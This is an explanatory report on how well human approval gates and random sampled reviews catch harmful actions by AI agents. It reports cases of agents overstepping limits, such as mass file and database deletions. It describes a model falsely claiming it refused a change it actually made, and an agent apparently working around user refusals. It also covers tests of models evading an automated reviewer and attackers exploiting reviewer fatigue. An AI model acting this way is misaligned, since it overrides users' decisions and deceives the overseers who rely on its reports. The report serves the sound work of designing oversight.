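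According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agents that companies build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that change something, though an agent's builder can change this. By contrast, recent versions of Claude Code now start in a mode where an automated checker reviews most risky actions, and a person sees a prompt only in certain cases, such as an attempt to delete the home folder. A buyer who hears that a product has "human approval" therefore needs to ask which actions trigger it under the settings the company will use.

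### When nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. For most deletions, payments and messages, the safe rule is to refuse, because the agent can usually ask again later. When Claude Code tries to delete a critical folder in its automatic mode, it shows the user a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands immediately, until the user sends a new message.

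What the agent does after a refusal also matters. Claude Code tells the model what to do instead, so that an unattended session can continue. This is useful when there is a harmless alternative, but the agent may also look for another way to do what the person has just refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable route or had worked around the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users refuse either a single action or the whole approach. For example, an agent told not to read a password file could still try to get the password another way, unless the user also ruled out anything that needs the password.

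Newer models may be better at respecting a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an automated reviewer denies an action. The model can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a weak setting to get past the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in this test. The result is encouraging, but a well-built approval gate should also catch models that do try again after a refusal.

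Refusing by default does harm in some tasks. If an agent discovers that a company's access key has leaked, an attacker can use the key until someone approves the request to disable it. OpenAI warns that its own safety checks on Astra may pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. A company can prepare for urgent cases by authorizing a narrow, reversible step in advance, such as suspending the key, and requiring approval for everything after that.

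Waiting can also cost more than the errors it prevents. In the payment example, the 100 largest payments carry an expected loss of $350 each. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong ones saves $280 per payment on average, or $277 after the $3 cost of the review. Suppose each invoice is for $35,000 and offers a 2% discount for early payment, worth $700. If waiting for approval made the company miss the discount on two payments in five, it would lose an average of $280 per payment, more than the review saves. Assigning a second approver for days when the first is away would probably be cheaper than giving up the check.

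Individual users tend to deal with the delay by removing the approval step. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding product Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could delete some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

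## Whether reviewers notice a dangerous request

An approval gate gives no protection if the reviewer approves out of habit, even when the gate holds every consequential action and shows exactly what each one will do. Researchers can test reviewers directly by showing them requests that should be refused and counting how many they refuse. In four experiments from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of these requests.

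### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated checker, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

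Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In 800 cases the checker blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the checker allowed. The tester and the checker therefore both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but points out that the checker still let through 11% of the commands.

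The testers did worse as sessions went on, while the checker's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers could have been more or less careful than developers at work, so the bias could be in either direction. None of the testers' own work was at risk, and in a disposable test environment approving a deletion may not even seem like a mistake. A developer with access to a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was assessing them, which usually makes people more careful, and developers at work have deadlines.

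Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the checker, even though a checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Some evidence from real work suggests the same. Anthropic used a model to grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these are shares of flagged sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work. The experiment is good evidence that people can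 miss an obvious danger in a run of routine requests, but a poor guide to how often a particular company's staff would miss one.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

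A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers notice dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all 10, along with 20 safe requests that they would rather handle another way. A careless reviewer refuses 30 requests at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful reviewer catches all of the dangerous ones, while the careless reviewer catches 3% of them on average.

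Anthropic compares the 97% with how users respond to plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't accept everything they are shown. But users can reject a plan because it leaves something out or takes the wrong approach, and those reasons don't apply to a routine command such as `git status`. Even users who read every word would probably reject far more plans than commands.

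The steps people take to avoid the requests are more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This is strong evidence that people find the requests tiresome, but weaker evidence that they are careless, because someone working inside a good sandbox loses little protection by turning the requests off.

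Mitchell and colleagues suggest better signs of fading attention, such as review time that stays the same while the agent's actions become more complicated, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work, which is more informative because a missed error is direct evidence of a lapse.

### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

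Yan tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry and were closer to the ordinary user of an email or shopping agent. Each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

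Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and 44 people decided on the rest. In the third, 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

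| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model filters the requests | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model filter worked as intended, passing all seven overreach actions to the participants and removing eight harmless requests. The participants still approved 142 of the 308 overreach requests. The gap of 5.7 percentage points between the first two designs is small enough to be chance, but the filter didn't make people noticeably stricter.

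The users' own rules did worst because most of them only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Most overreach therefore led to a request for approval, and participants approved 133 of 199 such requests. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first design remained significant, but the difference from the second did not.

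An approval in this study wasn't always a failure to notice. When people decided on every action, 88.2% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Excluding the phone call, this group blocked 67.6% of overreach. Some people offered $12 travel insurance will want it. The 59.6% therefore measures how often people refused unrequested actions, which only partly overlaps with how often they caught dangerous ones.

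Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted the participants' own answers, given before the simulated day, about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In the group with its own rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an action they had said the assistant should never take.

People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people overseeing coding agents. They tested the code and looked over its results but left out the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A company therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

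### A game full of threats

The largest set of decisions comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The game warns players about threats, which make up about 34% of the commands they see. The average player missed one in three of them.

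Players succeeded partly by blocking too many safe commands. 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears the output of an earlier build, 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every request.

The type of threat made a large difference:

| Type of command | Share missed |
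|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any other command. It runs a script that sent data to an outside address, and the script's text appeared in the agent's history just above the approval prompt. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

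Wauters cautions that this was a game and that real threats are much rarer. The players were also volunteers, and many were probably interested in the subject. The game is more useful for comparing kinds of command than for estimating how often people at work would miss a dangerous one.

### Why the catch rates differ

The experiments differ in how common bad requests were, what people expected, and how obvious the problem was in the request. Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens helps address the last difference. Each reviewer in the study saw six safe and six unsafe requests.

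| Reviewers | Bad requests | What they expected | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding session | One per session | A coding study | 13.6% |
| Volunteers who saw a bare description | 50% | To review requests | 45.0% |
| Non-programmers deciding on every action | 39% | To supervise an assistant | 59.6% |
| Game players | About 34% | Threats | About 66% |
| Volunteers who saw the consequence stated | 50% | To review requests | 75.8% |

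Clear danger is easier to catch, but that can't explain the lowest figure. The testers saw a clearly dangerous command and 86% of them approved it, while game players caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands. The commands weren't identical, but a gap this wide must come mostly from the situation. The players were looking for threats, while the testers had a coding job to finish and no reason to expect a trap.

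Warning reviewers about attacks probably accounts for part of the gap. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, without telling them about attacks. Fewer than one in ten noticed. Spotting deception in an agent's work is harder than judging a command, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The study also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people saw the warnings as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted people and made the problem easy to check.

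Better information also takes longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a bare description and 33.2 seconds with the consequence stated. Reviewers also refused more safe requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. That seems acceptable for a few high-stakes actions a day, but someone who faces a hundred requests is unlikely to keep spending the extra time.

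None of these experiments changed the rarity of danger while holding everything else fixed. Research on visual search has done that many times.

### Rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. They are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 40–60% of images contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did.

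People could make more errors because they get worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they become less willing to say "yes, there is one". Psychologists separate these with two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts each rate to a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means a person separates targets from other objects more accurately, and a higher c means they need more convincing before saying "yes".

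Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there" (a large rise in the response criterion, c), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (d′) did not reliably change.

A shift of this kind can greatly reduce the catch rate. The reviewer in the first section's example caught 80% of wrong actions and raised false alarms on 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12. Suppose that after weeks of finding almost nothing wrong, the same reviewer objects to only 1% of sound actions. With d′ unchanged, the catch rate falls to 42%. If the reviewer objects to only 0.1% of sound actions, it falls to 17%. A catch rate as low as the coding testers' is therefore possible even among people who would recognize the danger if asked about it.

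Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. Detection may be even worse when targets are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a phone game and found that people were very poor at spotting items that almost never appeared.

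The meta-analysis has two weaknesses. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's actions seldom find out so quickly, so their shift may be smaller. They also have to read and understand each request, which is a different task from scanning an X-ray.

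Even so, the pattern fits the testers' results well. It also implies that as developers make agents safer and dangerous requests become rarer, reviewers probably become less ready to object to those that remain.

One possible remedy is to plant extra targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T, or a block of 50 in which half had one. In a later experiment with two different targets, planting mainly helped people find the target that resembled the planted ones. A company that plants fake deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

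Becker and colleagues review earlier work on other remedies and report mixed results. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Filming people improved their searching overall, but they were still worse at finding rare targets. Adding a second reader helped in some studies but not in others.

### When more requests mean less protection

Rarity would make reviewers miss things even if they never got tired. Fatigue is a separate problem, and it raises the possibility that asking for more approvals makes a system less safe. Turan explores this with a simple model of a reviewer's reliability, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous request:

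r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th request, and then their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request. It reaches 0.6 at the 45th request and 0.2 at the 65th, and stays there.

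Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a day and 10 of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 100, average reliability is 0.556, and the reviewer stops about 5.6 of the ten. Now suppose a filter passes on only 40 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones. Average reliability rises to 0.94, and the reviewer stops 7.5. The filter misses two dangerous requests, but the reviewer still stops more in total because they are more attentive when they have fewer requests to review.

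Turan's simulation, which uses 125 example actions from a coding agent, produces the same pattern. With C = 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% at the best setting, where the reviewer saw 64% of actions.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is the fatigue curve, which Turan chose and did not fit to data from people. If the reviewer in the example above had a reliability of 0.9 regardless of workload, they would stop nine dangerous requests by reviewing all 100, but only 7.2 with the filter. The second assumption is that the filter is good at selecting dangerous requests. If it picked 40 requests at random, they would include about four dangerous ones, and the reviewer would stop fewer than four. Reviewing fewer requests helps only when the ones left out are much safer than the ones reviewed.

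The limited data on real reviewers partly support the curve. The coding testers' catch rate fell as sessions went on, but it started at 17%, compared with 100% in the model. In the browser game, players improved over the first few commands and got worse toward the end, although Wauters notes that time pressure may explain the decline. In Yan's study, people who faced 10 or 11 requests were no stricter than those who faced 18. This doesn't contradict the model, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, but it shows that fewer requests don't automatically bring more care.

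An attacker could also exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, which uses the same assumed curve, a guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has handled 44 requests, so the malicious one arrives 45th and gets through 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

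The safest way to reduce reviewers' load is to remove requests that don't need a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. As long as the sandbox contains the commands, nobody has to guess which requests a tired reviewer would have caught.

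### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers recover from tiredness after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also gradually weakens their judgment. People who review an agent's work instead of doing it themselves get less practice at the judgments that reviewing requires, and new staff may never learn to make them. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves human operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

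They add that hasty approvals could also harm the agents themselves. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training a model, hasty approvals reward whatever makes people approve quickly, such as confident summaries that skip the difficult parts. The model could become harder to oversee without anyone intending it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorize actions partway through a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and the explanations can be wrong.

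Their argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, studies of people using chatbots for tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts. None of the experiments above followed the same reviewers for months, and if reviewers catch fewer dangerous requests as a single coding session goes on, that doesn't show they have lost skill. Anthropic's usage data offer a small counterexample, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones do. They may be supervising differently without having lost any skill.

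The proposed remedies are easy enough to try before the question is settled. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit when the action goes ahead, and that employers stop rewarding volume alone. They acknowledge a drawback to monitoring reviewers, because a company could use the same records to judge their performance.

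### The cost of approving every payment

In the payment example, an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, and the wrong ones cost the company $50,000 if nobody checks. Reviewing every payment for three minutes costs $3,000. What this buys depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Loss prevented | Gain after review costs |
|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | $29,800 | $26,800 |
| 13.6% | $6,800 | $3,800 |
| 5% | $2,500 | −$500 |

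None of these rates comes from a study of invoice checking. The first is how often non-programmers refused unrequested actions. The other two are how often testers refused dangerous shell commands, and the 5% applies late in a session. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch large errors as often as small ones and that stopping a wrong payment prevents the whole loss.

On these numbers, reviewing every payment saves more than it costs if the catch rate is above 6%. But the 900 smaller payments cost $2,700 to review and carry only $15,000 of the expected loss, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if the catch rate is above 18%. At 13.6%, the company would do better to review only the 100 largest, especially if the other 900 requests also tire the reviewer.

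A careless review would probably take less than three minutes. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took 16 seconds over a bare description. At that speed, 1,000 reviews would cost about $270, and even a 5% catch rate would cover that. The company loses money when reviewers spend the full three minutes and still miss the errors, which could happen if a wrong account number looks just like a right one.

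False alarms add some work. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action refused about 6% of the actions they should have allowed. At that rate, 58 legitimate payments a month would wait for a second review.

The company could measure its own catch rate by planting fake errors. Adding 100 wrong payments to the 1,000 real ones would raise the share of wrong payments from 1% to 10% and cost $300 in review time. Each percentage point increase in the catch rate for real errors is worth $500 a month, so the fakes would cover their cost if they raised that rate by 0.6 points. The fakes would need to resemble the errors the agent actually makes, and the payment software would have to ensure that no money moved if a reviewer approved one.

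## What reviewing a random sample can and cannot reveal

A company that doubts its staff will read 1,000 payment requests a month carefully could let every payment run and have someone review a random 100 afterwards. At three minutes each, the reviews cost $300 a month instead of $3,000, and no supplier waits for an approval. The reviews could help the company catch individual wrong payments and show how often the agent makes them.

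Sampling is bad at catching individual errors. If ten of the 1,000 payments are wrong, a sample of 100 contains one of them on average. Even a perfect reviewer would never see the other nine, and the bank has already sent the money by the time the reviewer finds the one in the sample.

Sampling is much better at estimating how often the agent errs, because selection is random. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submitted papers to human experts, who accept 120. Because no expert has looked at the other 800, the AI reviewers could have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good papers. If the experts judged a random 192 of those 800, they could estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. Lawyers use the same method, called an elusion test, on documents that their screening has set aside.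 A company that reviews only the actions flagged by a filter or a customer can't tell how many errors are among the rest.

### How long it takes to find one error

Suppose a share p of the agent's actions is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share s of the wrong actions they see. A review of one randomly chosen action finds an error with probability ps and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If n reviews are independent of each other, they all find nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

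1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

For the payment agent, p is 0.01. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 60% of errors, which is close to the share of unrequested actions that Yan's participants refused.

| | Reviewer misses nothing | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one find in 100 reviews | 63% | 45% |
| Reviews needed for a 90% chance | 230 | 383 |
| Wrong payments made by then | 23 | 38 |
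| Loss at $5,000 each | $115,000 | $190,000 |

At 100 reviews a month, 230 reviews take a little over two months and 383 take almost four. A 90% chance is a cautious standard, so the company will often need fewer reviews than this. The first find takes 1/(ps) reviews on average, which is 100 for the perfect reviewer and 167 for the other.

The reviews can still pay for themselves. At a 60% catch rate, the reviewer finds 0.6 wrong payments a month on average. If the company recovers half the money, it saves $1,500 a month for $300 of work. But the bigger gain comes from learning why a payment went wrong. If the company traces one of them to an out-of-date supplier record that causes half the errors, correcting the record saves $25,000 every month.

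The formula counts only real errors. The reviewer will also object to some sound payments, so someone has to confirm each objection before the company acts on it.

### What a clean sample still allows

If an agent makes errors in 1% of its actions, even a perfect reviewer who checks 100 random actions will find no errors about 37% of the time. A clean sample therefore doesn't show that the agent makes no errors, but it does give a likely upper limit on the error rate. The usual limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n actions would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

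If a reviewer checks 100 actions and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3%. At that rate the agent would make 30 wrong payments a month, costing $150,000. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 5%, from the formula 3/(ns), where n is the number of actions reviewed and s is the share of errors the reviewer catches.

These limits are sometimes wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation in which an event with a known probability of 1 in 70, or 1.43%, never occurred in 256 trials. The rule of three would have put the rate below 1.2%. At the true rate, there is a 2.5% chance of seeing no events in 256 trials, so a company that checks many agents should expect a few such results.

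*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many recorded agent runs people must read to judge whether a test of AI agents is sound. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs are flawed, reviewers must find no flaws in 59 runs if they never miss one, in about 75 if they catch 80% of flaws, and in 119 if they catch half. If they do find flaws, reviewing about 200 runs is enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, as long as the true rate is under 10%.

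*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question staff at AI companies to check that they understand the work their AI systems produce. If staff would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, a 90% chance requires 45 audits and a 99% chance requires 90. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that when failures are rare, auditors should also use signs of trouble to choose their targets.

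Most samples are too small to rule out very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts out undecided about a model and treats releasing an unsafe one as 100 times worse than a needless delay. The regulator would need 915 clean tests to rule out a harm that occurs 1% of the time, 9,204 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

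A successful trial run before launch is also a very small sample. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on simulated office tasks, up to 32 times each, and checked the database after each run for irreversible changes outside the task. No model did damage on every run of any task. In the main set, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes produced damage, and a single run of these showed no damage 80% of the time. The most capable model did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, and an auditor would need about 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither certain nor extremely rare, so the figures don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary use.

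Small samples are also poor at showing changes in the error rate. If the rate is a steady 1%, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 payments a month will find no errors in 37% of months, one in another 37%, and two or more in the other 26%. A rise from zero errors to two is therefore very little evidence that the rate has changed. After a year, or 1,200 reviews, the reviewer would have found about 12 errors, enough to place the rate roughly between 0.5% and 1.7%.

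### The conditions sampling needs

For sampling to protect a company, several conditions have to hold:

- the company can undo the harm from an error, or afford to bear it, until a reviewer finds one;
- selection is random, and neither the agent nor the people who run it can predict it;
- errors come from a cause that recurs and that someone can fix;
- the reviewer can tell a right action from a wrong one after the event;
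- someone acts on what the reviews find.

A single catastrophic deletion fails the first condition. If an agent deletes a company's live database, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including that deletion, and the data is gone before anyone reviews it. Staff would notice the loss without a reviewer. Sampling could help only beforehand, by revealing a habit that later led to the deletion. For example, the PocketOS agent used a stray access token. If a reviewer had seen an agent use that token harmlessly the week before, they could have removed it. But if the agent had never done anything similar before the deletion, no earlier sample could have revealed the problem.

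Errors that come in clusters are easier to miss when a company samples whole days instead of individual payments. Suppose all ten wrong payments go out on one day because of a corrupted supplier file. If the company draws 100 individual payments at random from the whole month, it still has about a two in three chance of including at least one. If it saves effort by checking every payment from two of the month's 20 working days, the chance falls to one in ten. Clustering also makes the remaining errors easier to find after the first, since a reviewer can search the rest of that day's payments and probably find the other nine.

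Clusters also make a clean sample less informative when many of the reviews come from the same kind of task. Khurdi measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if damage is no more concentrated in some tasks than chance would produce, and 1 if every run of a task turns out the same way. Across 100 combinations of model and task, it was 0.21. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 100 reviews made up of ten runs of each of ten tasks are worth about

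100 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 35

independent reviews. The rule of three then gives a limit of nearly 9% instead of 3%. Khurdi's tasks were unusual, so the correlation for a payment agent could be quite different, but a company can avoid most of the problem by spreading its reviews over many suppliers and days.

Updating the agent partway through a month can change its error rate. Suppose a new model raises the rate from 1% to 5% after the first 500 of the month's 1,000 payments. The month's average of 3% then describes neither model. A reviewer who misses nothing needs to check 45 of the new model's payments for a 90% chance of finding an error. If the reviewer checks one payment in ten, the new model will have made 450 payments by then, about 22 of them wrong. If the reviewer checks all of the first 45 payments after the update, only two or three wrong payments will have gone out. This takes no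 more reviews in total, so companies should concentrate their reviews just after an update. They should also restart the count, because clean reviews of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewers have more time than an approver and can see what happened, but they may misjudge an action because they are looking at the wrong record. One of Khurdi's tasks involved a change that needed approval from a review board, so the agent should have stopped and waited. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but said it had refused. Anyone who read only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe. The other model families that Khurdi tested mostly did not do this. In a separate group of three models, the software that scored the tasks also misjudged runs, counting 18 of 20 damaging ones as successes because it checked only the parts of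 the database that the task mentioned.

Other failures, such as bad reasoning or a skipped tool, may not show in the final output, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that experts regularly inspect a sample of the agent's full sequence of steps. For example, a payment can be correct only because the agent guessed the right account number. The reviewer of a payment therefore needs the bank's record, the original invoice and the log of the agent's steps.

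The findings also need consequences. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that give staff too little notice to study. A failed audit would pause the release of everything that depends on the work until staff fix the problem, and repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release. A milder rule would probably be enough for the payment agent. When a reviewer confirms a wrong payment, the company would hold similar payments until someone has found the cause and searched past payments for the same error.

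### Sampling more where the stakes are high

The 100 largest payments account for $35,000 of the $50,000 expected monthly loss, so the company could review 60 of them and 40 of the other 900. Those 100 reviewed payments would account for about $21,700 of the expected loss, compared with $5,000 for a simple random sample of 100. Dividing actions into groups and sampling each at its own rate is called stratified sampling.

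The company then has to correct its estimate of the error rate. Suppose the reviewer finds four wrong payments among the 60 large ones and none among the 40 small ones. Then 4% of the reviewed payments are wrong, but large payments are overrepresented. Each reviewed large payment represents 100/60, or about 1.7, large payments, so the estimate is 6.7 wrong payments out of 1,000, or 0.7%. Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting after deliberately reading more of the runs their software had flagged. The true rate could be higher, though, because finding no errors in 40 small payments is still consistent with an error rate of about 7% among small payments. If the company randomly samples too few small payments, it will lose the ability to notice a problem among them.

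Financial auditors often go further and make a transaction's chance of selection proportional to its value, a method called monetary unit sampling. If payment values were distributed the same way as expected losses, about 70 of the company's 100 reviews would go to the 100 largest payments. The method suits errors that cost the whole amount of a payment, but it would be poor at finding a small test payment that a fraudster makes to check whether an account works.

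In acceptance sampling, a factory inspector tests a few random items from a batch, and the factory rejects the whole batch if too many fail. This works because the batch stays in the warehouse until the inspector has finished. An agent's payments have usually gone out before anyone reviews them, but the company could hold each day's 50 payments until the evening and check a random ten before releasing them. This check would be much better at catching a problem that affects many payments than an isolated error. If a corrupted file had made ten of the 50 payments wrong, the sample would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If only one payment were wrong, the sample would include it 20% of the time.

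Random reviews have other uses in a company that doesn't check every action. For example, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using expert reviews of pilot answers to decide which answers an AI system may release on its own.

### Many quick checks or a few thorough ones

The catch rate s depends partly on how much work goes into each review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked short financial briefs against company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Each lookup let the reviewer check one figure. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure.

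The first lookup helped most because the reviewer didn't choose it at random. It landed on the wrong figure about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Lijo compares the results with a formula from search theory, in which each extra unit of effort finds a constant share of whatever the reviewer has missed so far:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the effort spent on a review, and κ is the average effort needed to find an error when one exists. The formula fitted the results better than a straight line, with κ at about three lookups.

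If extra effort on each review brings smaller and smaller gains, many quick checks can find more errors than a few thorough ones. Suppose 1% of briefs contain an error and the reviewer has time for 900 lookups. Checking 100 briefs completely finds one error on average, while a single lookup in each of 900 briefs finds almost three. But once opening a brief takes as long as about three lookups, complete checks find more errors for the same effort. This probably applies to payments, since a reviewer who has found the invoice might as well compare both the amount and the account number. Also, no number of quick checks will find an error that only shows up after several steps.

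Thorough review also misses problems, so a company shouldn't set s to 1 in its calculations just because reviewers look at everything. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model that examined every action in recorded agent runs caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When it examined only the actions that set off a simpler filter, it needed about 71% fewer checks, still caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs, and flagged 5.9% of the safe ones.

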